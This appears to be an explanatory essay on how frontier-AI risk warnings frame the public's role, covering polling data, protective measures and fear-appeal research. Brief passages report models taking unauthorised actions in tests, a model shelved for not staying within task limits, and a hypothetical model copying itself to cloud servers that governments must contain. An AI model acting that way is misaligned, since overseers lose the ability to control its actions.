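# How public communication about frontier AI risk should frame the public's role

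## The two roles a risk message can give the public

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AI companies, researchers and governments mostly warn the public about three risks from these systems. The first is misuse, where a person or state could use a model to break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The third is damage to society, for example through mass job losses or people forgetting how to make their own decisions.

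Anyone who writes such a warning has to settle what they want from the reader. Take an invented case, in which a laboratory has trained a model that finds and exploits flaws in everyday software. A warning might run like this:

> A new AI model can break into ordinary software in hours. Turn on automatic updates on all your devices tonight. Then write to your representative and demand a law that bars public access to this model until independent testers have cleared it.

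Another writer, with the same facts, might produce this:

> A new AI model can break into ordinary software in hours. Nobody knows yet how well it would do against a well-defended network. Automatic updates close many of the security holes it could use. The laboratory could release the model to everyone, which would help companies find flaws in their own software but also help criminals. Or it could restrict the model to vetted users, which would slow criminals down but leave small firms without the tool.

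The version with the instructions is a mobilising message. Its writer wants people to do, accept or demand something, and will judge its success by updates installed, letters sent and support for the law. The version with the options is an explanatory message, meant to help people understand the risk and the choices. To check that they do, the writer would have to ask them what the model can do, what is still unknown and what drawbacks each option has.

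Suppose a reader of the explanatory version can answer all of that and concludes that restricting the model is a bad idea. The explainer has succeeded, but a mobiliser would count this reader as a failure. The reverse is true of someone who updates their phone that night with no idea why.

The two texts share much of their content (both mention updates), and the explanatory one isn't neutral either. It gives the benefit of a wide release before the harm, and reversing the order might well make readers warier. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who work on catastrophic risks, treats such framing as unavoidable, even for a writer who doesn't want to mobilise anyone. The two kinds of message differ in the test the writer applies afterwards.

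### What risk communication is for

Specialists in risk communication were arguing about that test long before frontier AI existed. The field's best-known definition comes from *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication, from the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee defined risk communication as an "interactive process" in which people, groups and institutions exchange information and opinions. It noted that people had until then mostly used the term for one-way messages from experts to everyone else. The full definition, which *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* reproduces, also includes messages that are not strictly about the danger, such as a complaint about an earlier warning or an opinion on the agency in charge.

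The same review finds four functions in the literature, though one message need not serve all of them. Enlightenment means helping people understand a risk, and behaviour change means getting them to act to reduce it. Trust means building the credibility of the institutions that manage the risk, and participation means providing procedures for dialogue, settling conflicts and planning together. In the invented case, a laboratory that publishes its failed tests so that people will believe its next statement is trying to build trust, while a government that convenes a citizens' panel on release rules is inviting participation.

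The disagreement is over the first two. In *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication*, a paper from around the same time as the committee's report, Renn asked whether communicators should aim to change behaviour or only exchange information about dangers and remedies. Most of the writers he had read clearly favoured changing behaviour.

The committee considered risk communication successful when the people involved understand the issues better and feel adequately informed within the limits of what is known. It rejected the idea that success means getting the audience to accept the communicator's view. Because people have different interests and values, the committee thought nobody should expect better understanding to bring them all to the same conclusion. It also worried that advice that only made communicators more effective would serve the communicators and could make the exchange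 worse.

The test's requirement that people feel adequately informed looks weak. A soothing leaflet can make them feel that way when they are not, so the requirement of better understanding has to matter more. The committee did not rule out persuasion. It said that how far public officials may go beyond informing people was one of the hardest questions it faced, and it advised officials who want to advocate unusually strongly to seek approval through the democratic process first. Its recommendations concern government agencies and large corporations. A campaign group presumably has more room to persuade, because it holds no public office.

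Many organisations claim both aims at once. The Food Standards Agency's *Communicating Risk* says the British regulator's messages aim to change behaviour and to support informed decisions, and concedes that this is not straightforward. *Risk communications*, a piece of public health guidance on emergencies, lists informed decisions, "positive behaviour change" and trust in a single sentence. The Effective Altruism Forum review calls "inform people about AI risk" too vague a goal and suggests instead informing people about AI risks in order to motivate certain career choices, which is a mobilising aim.

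A food regulator can usually inform people and persuade them at the same time, because nearly everyone who understands food poisoning wants to avoid it. Combining these aims is harder with frontier AI, because people who have followed the arguments about a pause in training may support or oppose one. A sender who claims both aims then has to say which takes priority.

### Complying with a measure and pressing for one

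"Mobilise" covers two different kinds of request, and the invented warning contained both. Turning on updates is compliance, because a protective measure (the software patch) already exists and the reader carries it out. Accepting a limit on who may use a model is also compliance. Writing to a representative is pressure, because the measure does not exist yet and the reader is trying to get the government to create it.

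Renn treats the two roles separately. He lists encouraging individuals to protect themselves under behaviour change. He discusses pressure elsewhere in his paper, where he compares public disputes over risk to a play that rival groups stage, with the public as audience and sometimes as referee. The more public support a group wins, the harder it can push the authorities for resources, usually at someone else's expense. For example, if environmentalists win enough support, they can press for money to move from industry to pollution control, so industry works just as hard on public opinion to stop the transfer.

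The distinction matters for judging evidence. Someone who installs a software patch immediately reduces their own exposure, whatever other people do, and the software company can count the installations. A letter to a legislator reduces risk only if enough other people write, the legislator responds and the resulting law works, which may take years to find out. A campaign that got millions of people to install a patch would therefore be weak evidence that a similar campaign could get them to demand a licensing law. People who press for a law also take part in making a decision, rather than carrying out one that somebody else has made, which brings this sort of mobilising close to the participation function.

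Public pressure can also favour less protection. Renn's list includes an "attitude change function", under which a sender may try to raise or lower acceptance of a source of risk. A laboratory that urges the public to welcome an early release is mobilising people just as much as a campaigner who urges them to oppose it.

### Who sends the warnings

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* takes a list of the parties to a risk dispute from the researcher Palmlund, with climate change as the example: those who bear the risk, their advocates, those who generate it, researchers, arbiters and informers. Most of these roles also apply to AI. Campaigners are the advocates, governments are the arbiters, and journalists are the informers. Laboratories fit badly because they generate the risk and also issue some of the most prominent warnings about it. Technology leaders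 have warned of the threat and called for steps to slow AI down, while President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a report on an October 2026 poll.

Each kind of sender wants something different from the public:

- Governments want people to follow instructions in an emergency and to accept official decisions the rest of the time. Some would also like less alarm.
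- Laboratories want customers, a say in the rules and a name for candour. A warning about how powerful a model is also advertises the model.
- Researchers mostly want people to understand their findings, though attention and funding are welcome too.
- Campaigners want pressure on governments and companies, and are the most likely of the four to say so openly.

These are tendencies, and many people don't fit them. But the committee behind the 1989 definition observed that the people most motivated to communicate about a risk often have the biggest stake in the decision. Its example was the pesticide ethylene dibromide. In 1984 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency described contamination as a long-term problem that tolerance guidelines were handling adequately. At about the same time, health officials in Massachusetts and Florida were taking contaminated grain products off the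 shelves, food industry experts were playing down the danger, and environmental scientists were attacking the government for doing nothing.

Someone who warns of a risk without an institution behind them may not be heard at all. Renn describes Joel Nobel, a Philadelphia physician who in 1981 measured radon in his own home at nearly 14 times the level often regarded as safe. He had good contacts in the national press but got only passing attention, because no agency or organised group took up his concern. In 1985 a more dramatic case alarmed the state of Pennsylvania, which launched a survey, and the press then covered the subject at length. If AI works the same way, governments, laboratories and large campaign groups have a good deal of control over which risks reach the public and in which of the two forms.

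### What people already think about AI

The audience for these messages is already uneasy. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The latest results, published in August in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), were 52% more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

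The share of people who are concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Even so, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. It's hard to say how much public warnings contributed to these changes, because the survey question is about AI in daily life and many people probably have jobs in mind when they answer it (71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years).

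Polls that name the extreme risks give very different numbers depending on the wording. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, breaks that down into 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That slightly overstates the result, since the pollsters asked about concern over what AI "could potentially" do. When Ipsos asked Americans in October, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, how big various risks were, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH.

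Roser's broader claim is better supported. He compared five surveys that recruited people at random, with different questions and answer options, and every one found more Americans negative about AI than positive. He also stresses that concern crosses party lines, and Pew's results support this, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The parties differ more on how severe the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious". YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, a method Roser excluded as prone to bias, but the Ipsos poll used a random sample and also found a gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

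The public also supports protective measures, at least in general terms. Quinnipiac found that 86% favour independent safety standards for AI companies. An AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% think AI is moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped.

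British opinion looks similar, though the evidence is thinner. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* covers a King's College London survey that was taken some time after a 2025 jobs forecast and asked respondents about it. 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slows development.

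All of these pollsters brought up AI themselves, whereas Gallup asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In July 2026 fewer than 0.5% gave an answer about technology. By the autumn, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the category closest to AI, advancement of computers and technology, had reached 1%, against 26% for government and 17% for the cost of living. The category is a rough fit, and someone who fears that AI will take their job may simply have answered "jobs". Even so, salience is low compared with the 73% concern about human survival. The gap makes more sense given how little effort it takes to tell an interviewer that one is concerned. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, caution that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about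 it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

Most Americans lean towards worry about AI once somebody raises the subject, but hardly any raise it unprompted, so a mobiliser's main difficulty is getting AI to compete with the cost of living for their attention. An explainer has a different problem, because none of these questions tested whether the worried majority could say what a frontier model can do, or what they would have to give up for any protective measure.

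## What the public can do about frontier AI risk

Protective measures vary widely in what they require from the public. A software patch does nothing until somebody installs it, so it requires individual action. Restricting a model to vetted users requires only that everyone else tolerate the restriction. A training pause that binds every company requires political support, because only governments could impose one. Other measures require nothing from the public, because a company can take them without the public noticing.

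Companies and governments carry out nearly everything in this table:

| Protective measure | Who carries it out | Who bears the cost | What it needs from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates | Software makers write them, users and organisations install them | Users, through interruptions and the odd faulty update | Individual action |
| Checks against voice-clone fraud | Anyone who gets a call asking for money | The person who checks, in a few minutes and some awkwardness | Individual action |
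| Identity checks and restricted access to models | AI companies | People and firms without access, and AI companies through lost sales | Consent, and political support if the limits are to bind every company |
| Monitoring of use | AI companies | Users, through lost privacy and wrongly blocked requests | Consent |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Companies that make DNA | Those companies and the laboratories that buy from them | Nothing day to day, but political support for a legal requirement |
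| Slower release | AI companies | AI companies, and people who would have benefited sooner | Consent, and political support if companies won't do it voluntarily |
| Pause in training | AI companies, or governments that order one | AI companies, their investors and future users | Political support, unless a company pauses of its own accord |
| Temporary loss of AI services | Governments, AI companies and cloud companies | Everyone who relies on the services | Consent, and some way of managing without them |

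### Updates and phone calls

AI has strengthened the case for installing updates quickly. When a software maker issues a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong, which makes any device without the patch an easy target. AI models speed up that work and also find more flaws, so there are more patches to install and less time to install them. *Change your update habits now that Mythos brings new security risks*, a column in the Standard-Examiner, a regional American newspaper, advised phone owners to install every update as soon as they hear of it and to expect a second one soon after. It used to make sense to wait a little before a major update, until somebody else had found the bugs.

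Updates help only while a device's maker still issues them. *Artificial intelligence devices exposed admin pages*, a guide from the Isle of Man's cyber security centre, advises against buying devices that have lost support. Patients also can't protect the medical records on a hospital's server by securing their own phones.

In voice-clone fraud, the fraudster uses a recording of someone's voice to generate new speech, then rings a relative and asks for money. The relative can guard against this by hanging up and calling the person back on a number they already have. Weeks's *What Claude Mythos means for your security* recommends doing this for any urgent request for money or data. It is a personal newsletter, not official guidance, but the advice is sound because copying a voice doesn't give the fraudster control of the real person's phone.

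Singapore's government has gone further by letting people practise. In March 2026 it piloted a national exercise with simulated scam calls in which AI impersonated government officials, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*. The agency also counted about 4,800 reports of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) in 2025, 21% fewer than in 2024, even though AI has made convincing fakes cheaper to make. That's only mildly reassuring, because people don't report attempts they don't notice.

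Voice cloning is one of the few dangers that people can guard against by themselves, but frontier AI only partly causes it. Much cheaper and narrower systems can also clone a voice.

### What cyber agencies told ordinary users

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that succeeds at finding and exploiting software flaws far more often than earlier models. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, recommended a "patch every day mentality". ASD (2026) suggested applying every patch whatever its severity rating, because attackers can chain several minor flaws together. People at home could follow much of this advice, but ASD wrote it for businesses and government.

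Other agencies addressed the same audience. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 15 April, explains how organisations can prepare. The next day, Isle of Man CSC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) reminded business leaders and technical teams to protect their systems, but added that there was no immediate threat. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) addressed senior leaders and network defenders. British ministers wrote to business leaders. In May, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

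In June the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for a "whole-of-society" response. But in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), all five practical actions are for leaders of organisations. They should:

- expose fewer systems to outside networks
- patch faster
- deal with software that no longer gets support
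- tighten control over who can reach critical systems
- rehearse what to do after a breach

Singapore eventually published advice for individuals on 28 July, when two of its agencies issued joint guidance on using generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA and IMDA issue generative AI advisory* (2026), the agencies advise people to protect their personal information, verify AI-generated content before relying on it or sharing it, and keep healthy boundaries with AI systems. Most of this advice concerns people's own use of chatbots, and very little concerns what a stranger with a powerful model might do to them. The same is true of Singapore's advice on OpenClaw, a program that lets AI carry out tasks on a user's computer. The main precautions listed in Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*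 include keeping sensitive data out of the program's reach and personally approving any high-risk action.

The agencies had good reasons to focus on organisations, which run the most exposed systems and hold most of the data worth stealing. They also had little new advice for the public. Even the Five Eyes agencies acknowledged that the actions they recommended were "not new", only more urgent, and existing public guidance, such as New Zealand's Own Your Online, already covers passwords, updates and scams. But people who read about Mythos in April and wondered what to do were more likely to find an answer in a newspaper column than in these official statements.

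### Keeping powerful models away from most users

Sims (2026) reported in *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and invited major technology companies, cyber security firms, the bank JPMorgan Chase and several dozen other organisations to test it privately, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The restriction gives software makers time to fix their products before criminals get the same tool.

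In September 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to ordinary customers in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. The equivalent for biology would be to check that a user works at a legitimate laboratory before the model answers questions about dangerous pathogens.

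Restricted access leaves small firms without the tool and also stops outsiders from checking the company's claims. Isle of Man CSC noted in April that nobody independent had yet evaluated Mythos Preview, because so few organisations could use it.

Restricting access also works only while no comparable model is freely available. Researchers have shown that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, according to ASD in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Reproducing a discovery is probably easier than making it, since the researchers may have known roughly where to look. But in its 30 April update, ASD also expected the cost of running capable models to keep falling until individual attackers could afford them. Restricting access therefore gives people time to install patches, but how much time is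 hard to predict.

Monitoring use catches some of the misuse that access limits miss. The AI company scans requests for signs that someone is preparing an attack, then blocks those requests or closes the account. This requires users to accept that software, and occasionally a person, may read what they type. Users who object can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, but criminals can also do this to avoid monitoring. Monitoring may also have to cover the models themselves. After models took unauthorised actions during tests this summer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

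Screening DNA synthesis orders requires the least from ordinary people. Someone who has used a model to design a dangerous virus still has to obtain the genetic material, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist manufacturers. Manufacturers that screen compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, though a new design that resembles none of those organisms might get through. People who never buy DNA won't notice the screening. But it costs money, and manufacturers that skip it can undercut those that don't, so it works much better as a legal requirement. The public's only role is to support making it one.

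### Slower releases and pauses in training

A company can slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). Delaying a release keeps a finished model from users, while pausing training stops the company from making a more capable one. People outside the company may not know about a pause unless the company tells them.

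The difficulty is getting everyone to slow down together. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the general idea and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Companies and governments would carry out all three, and the public's part would be to press for the second and third, which no company can deliver alone.

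Developers have already made voluntary promises called if-then commitments, which name a dangerous ability in advance (the "if") and the safeguards the developer will adopt once a model has it (the "then"). In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Without verification and enforcement, they argue, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals usually overrides such commitments. If they are right, a lasting pause needs government backing, which probably depends on support from voters.

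### Losing AI services in an emergency

The last measure in the table is the one people would notice most. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Somebody would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge, with the legal power to get access to the cloud company and order a shutdown. Customers unconnected to the problem could lose services they depend on, possibly at an hour's notice.

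Britain's official risk planning mostly leaves out events of this kind. It ranks risks by likelihood and impact, and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as gradually worsening other risks, not as a possible source of a sudden crisis. Mengesha and colleagues think planners should stop trying to pick the most likely disaster. An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

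Researchers have proposed asking which government capabilities would help across many different crises. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and rate each one against scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. In a pilot, containing deployed models was rated decisive, with tolerable side effects, in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability. Existing institutions looked better prepared for biological and cyber emergencies than for loss of control.

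These numbers are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, did the ratings itself, and says it treats the results as tentative. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on them. Nearly all the preparation is work for governments, and the public's part is to tolerate the interruption and have a fallback. A small business that answers its customers with a chatbot could make sure that someone on the staff can still answer them without it.

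### Why one person can do so little

For most of the risks from frontier AI, individuals have no way to protect themselves comparable to quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. A smoker who quits cuts their own risk of lung cancer, even if everyone else goes on smoking. Someone who gets vaccinated usually gains some protection, and often protects others by being less likely to pass the disease on. But a person who gives up chatbots only takes one customer away from a company that will train its next model anyway. No precaution at home affects whether a stranger gets a model's help with a biological weapon, although a vaccine or a mask might help later if there were an outbreak. It's hard to think of anything one person could do to reduce their own exposure to a system that has escaped its operators' control.

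Fraud and attacks on personal devices are the clearest exceptions, since calling back to verify a request and installing updates do reduce a person's own risk. People also control how they use AI. They can keep private documents out of chatbots, and they can keep making their own decisions so that they are less likely to forget how. Individual action helps only partly with job losses. Retraining may save one worker's income, but it does little to change the total number of jobs, and the worker has to guess which occupations will last.

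For the few risks that people can reduce themselves, a mobilising message can ask them to do something useful the same day, such as updating their devices. For other risks, such as engineered biological viruses, it can ask only for consent or political pressure. An explanatory message that clearly describes a danger readers can't affect may lower their self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they can do something about it.

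### What the public supports, and at what price

Most of these measures depend on people's consent or political support, which the British, like Americans, give in large numbers when the question is general. *UK Compass* reports on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with an effective sample of 2,774 British adults. In that survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. The report also cites polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89% put safety ahead of speed even if that slows development.

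*UK Compass* presents its 85% as a continued rise in support for regulation, from 62% in 2023 and 72% in 2024/25. Support may well be rising, but these figures don't establish that, because the questions differ. When asked to choose between stronger laws and voluntary guidelines, some people probably choose laws because they don't trust AI companies, without being enthusiastic about regulation. 80% also distrust the government's ability to control AI.

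Slower development is a kind of sacrifice, but a vague one that seems to fall on somebody else. *UK Compass* came closer to testing a real sacrifice by asking people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. People favoured the protective side by between three and seven to one on independent oversight, copyright, children's safety and national control of technology. Opinion was close to balanced on digital identity and sharing National Health Service data with technology companies, with only seven points between the two sides on health data. The report's summary that people "pick safety every time" leaves out these two close results.

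Health data was the only one of the six issues where people were offered something concrete in return, namely better services. Support for protection may fall once people can see what they would lose, but this comparison can't establish that because the issues differ in many other ways. A proper test would ask about the same measure with and without mentioning that loss, and the survey did not do this.

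Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US. Participants saw pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers separate the effects of each feature.

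People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points (roughly 56% to 44%), about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference held for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and in every country except China, where the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. It was weaker among people with good educations, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. This may matter to campaigners, since politicians and officials tend to come from this group.

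A 12-point gap is far smaller than the gap between 85% and 10%, partly because of the experiment's design, in which the other two features also influenced each choice. Still, it suggests that many people who would tell a pollster that AI needs stronger laws also care about innovation, and will sometimes choose it. Innovation is also an abstract thing to lose, and nobody in the experiment had to consider paying more, showing a passport or waiting a year for a model they wanted.

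The evidence conflicts on whether politics also affects support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of left-right ideology. Their data probably deserves more weight because it is two and a half years newer and covers more countries, but the German study measured politics by voting intention, which can reflect party loyalties that a left-right scale misses.

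None of these three surveys covered the measures that would affect people most, such as an identity check before using a powerful model, a company reading their requests, or a week without AI services. A campaigner who cites the 85% as a mandate for identity checks would be overstating the result, especially as Britons in the same survey were almost evenly divided on digital identity.

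## How a frightening message leads to action or avoidance

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to motivate a protective response. Examples include an anti-smoking advertisement that shows a diseased lung and a request to sign a petition because AI could kill everyone. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly on health risks. In some experiments frightened people did what the message recommended, and in others they ignored it or did the opposite.

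The best-known explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories could explain why some fear appeals succeed but had trouble explaining why others backfire. Witte proposed that frightened people compare the threat with what they can do about it, and act only if they think they can do enough.

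### Judging the threat, then the remedy

According to the model, a reader first judges the threat by its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, the reader stops there and does nothing. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In 1988 the US government advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people bothered, because they thought radon was less serious than it is and assumed their own homes had less of it than average.

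A reader who does take the threat seriously becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended response works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. If the message doesn't mention a response, readers rely on what they already believe to judge efficacy.

How people respond depends on how the two judgements compare. Someone who thinks "I could get skin cancer, but sunscreen prevents it and I can easily put it on" will probably buy sunscreen. Witte calls this danger control. Someone who thinks "I could get skin cancer and it's too late to prevent it" is just as frightened but sees no way to reduce the danger, so they try to reduce the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, decide that the warning is exaggerated, or resent the sender for trying to manipulate them. Witte calls this fear control, and it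 makes people feel better without reducing the danger.

The model also implies that a communicator can overdo the threat. A reader who is moderately confident in a precaution takes it more seriously as the threat grows, until the threat seems too big for it. Beyond that "critical point", they give up on the precaution and start managing their fear.

Witte thought fear control was most likely with risks that people find both dreadful and unfamiliar, such as nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European governments assured people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radioactivity. Frontier AI probably belongs to the same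 group of risks, since it is new, hard to observe and, in the worst scenarios, catastrophic.

### Scoring two messages

Witte and her colleagues turned the model into a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale. People rate how far they agree with statements about severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. The researcher adds up the threat answers and the efficacy answers separately, then subtracts:

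**score = efficacy total − threat total**

A positive score indicates danger control, so the communicator can keep stressing the threat alongside the remedy. A negative score indicates fear control, so the communicator should talk only about what people can do.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how one reader might react to two messages. The reader responds to two statements for each belief on a scale from 1 to 7, as in Witte's examples.

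| Invented answers | "Update your phone today" | "AI may end humanity" |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 + 4 | 7 + 7 |
| Susceptibility | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| **Threat total** | **17** | **23** |
| Response efficacy | 6 + 5 | 2 + 2 |
| Self-efficacy | 7 + 6 | 2 + 1 |
| **Efficacy total** | **24** | **7** |
| **Score** | **24 − 17 = +7** | **7 − 23 = −16** |

According to the model, this reader will update the phone and try not to think about extinction. If the writer adds a petition for a licensing law to the extinction warning, self-efficacy might rise to 6 + 6 because signing is easy. But response efficacy rises only to 3 + 3, because the reader doubts that a signature will achieve much. The efficacy total is now 18 and the score is −5, which still indicates fear control. Extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, so it takes a lot of efficacy to outweigh it.

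The scoring rule can misclassify people who don't feel threatened by AI. A reader might agree that extinction would be terrible but be sure it won't happen. Their two susceptibility answers would each be 1, making the threat total 16 and the score 7 − 16 = −9. The rule would class this reader as managing their fear, although the model predicts that people who see no real threat will ignore the message. There may be many such readers, since only a third of Americans in the October Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction.

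Subtracting raw totals also assumes that a point of threat is equivalent to a point of efficacy. Witte's formal version avoids this by standardising both totals, so that each measures how far a person is from the sample's average. But the average score is then always zero, and about half of any sample will usually be classed as controlling their fear, however mild the message was. In her two pilot studies the groups were close in size, with 20 people in danger control and 19 in fear control in one, and 78 and 67 in the other. A standardised score may help identify which readers are more likely to avoid a subject, but it can't show whether a message has made the public as a whole avoid it.

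The pilot studies gave the rule only weak support. Witte had 40 students read an AIDS prevention message in the first study and 146 in the second. In both, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms. But in the larger study, the two groups hardly differed in whether they intended to use condoms, and the difference in reported use six weeks later could easily have been due to chance. Witte described the results as preliminary.

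### What happens on average

Witte and Allen's 2000 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies of fear appeals to estimate their average effects, largely supported the model. Strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones did. People changed their behaviour most when a strong fear appeal came with a strong efficacy message, and they were most defensive when it came with a weak one.

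Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, assembled a much larger collection, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They included only experiments that compared a group given a more frightening message with a group given a milder message, a neutral one or none at all. For each sample, they averaged whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour the experimenters had measured. The overall effect was 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so an average person who saw the fear appeal ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest but fairly consistent, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

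Several of their more detailed results are relevant to AI:

- Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one.
- Messages that recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, had an effect of 0.43. For repeated behaviour, such as exercise, it was 0.21.
- Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). This comparison rests on only 21 samples and has a wide margin of error.
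- Messages that stressed severity without susceptibility changed attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both did change behaviour.

The result for high and moderate fear suggests that persuasion levels off as messages get more frightening, with no sign of a collapse. This doesn't support Witte's critical point, but it doesn't refute it either, because she expected a collapse only where efficacy is too low for the threat, and these 21 samples mixed different levels of efficacy.

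The severity result is a problem for many extinction warnings, which describe an enormous harm to humanity but say little about why the reader should expect to be among the victims. Such warnings might lead someone to tell a pollster they are concerned without leading them to act.

The average effect may also overstate how much a fear appeal would affect the general public, because more than half of the samples consisted of university students. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average was only 0.14, with a confidence interval that starts at zero.

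Making people afraid is much easier than getting them to act. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, frightening messages raised it by a full standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined experiments on drivers and found that threatening messages had a large effect on fear (r = 0.64). But in the 27 road safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on what people thought, intended or did was 0.11, which could have been due to chance. A campaigner who tests an AI video by asking viewers how frightened they feel will probably overestimate what it achieves.

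### Why another analysis disagrees

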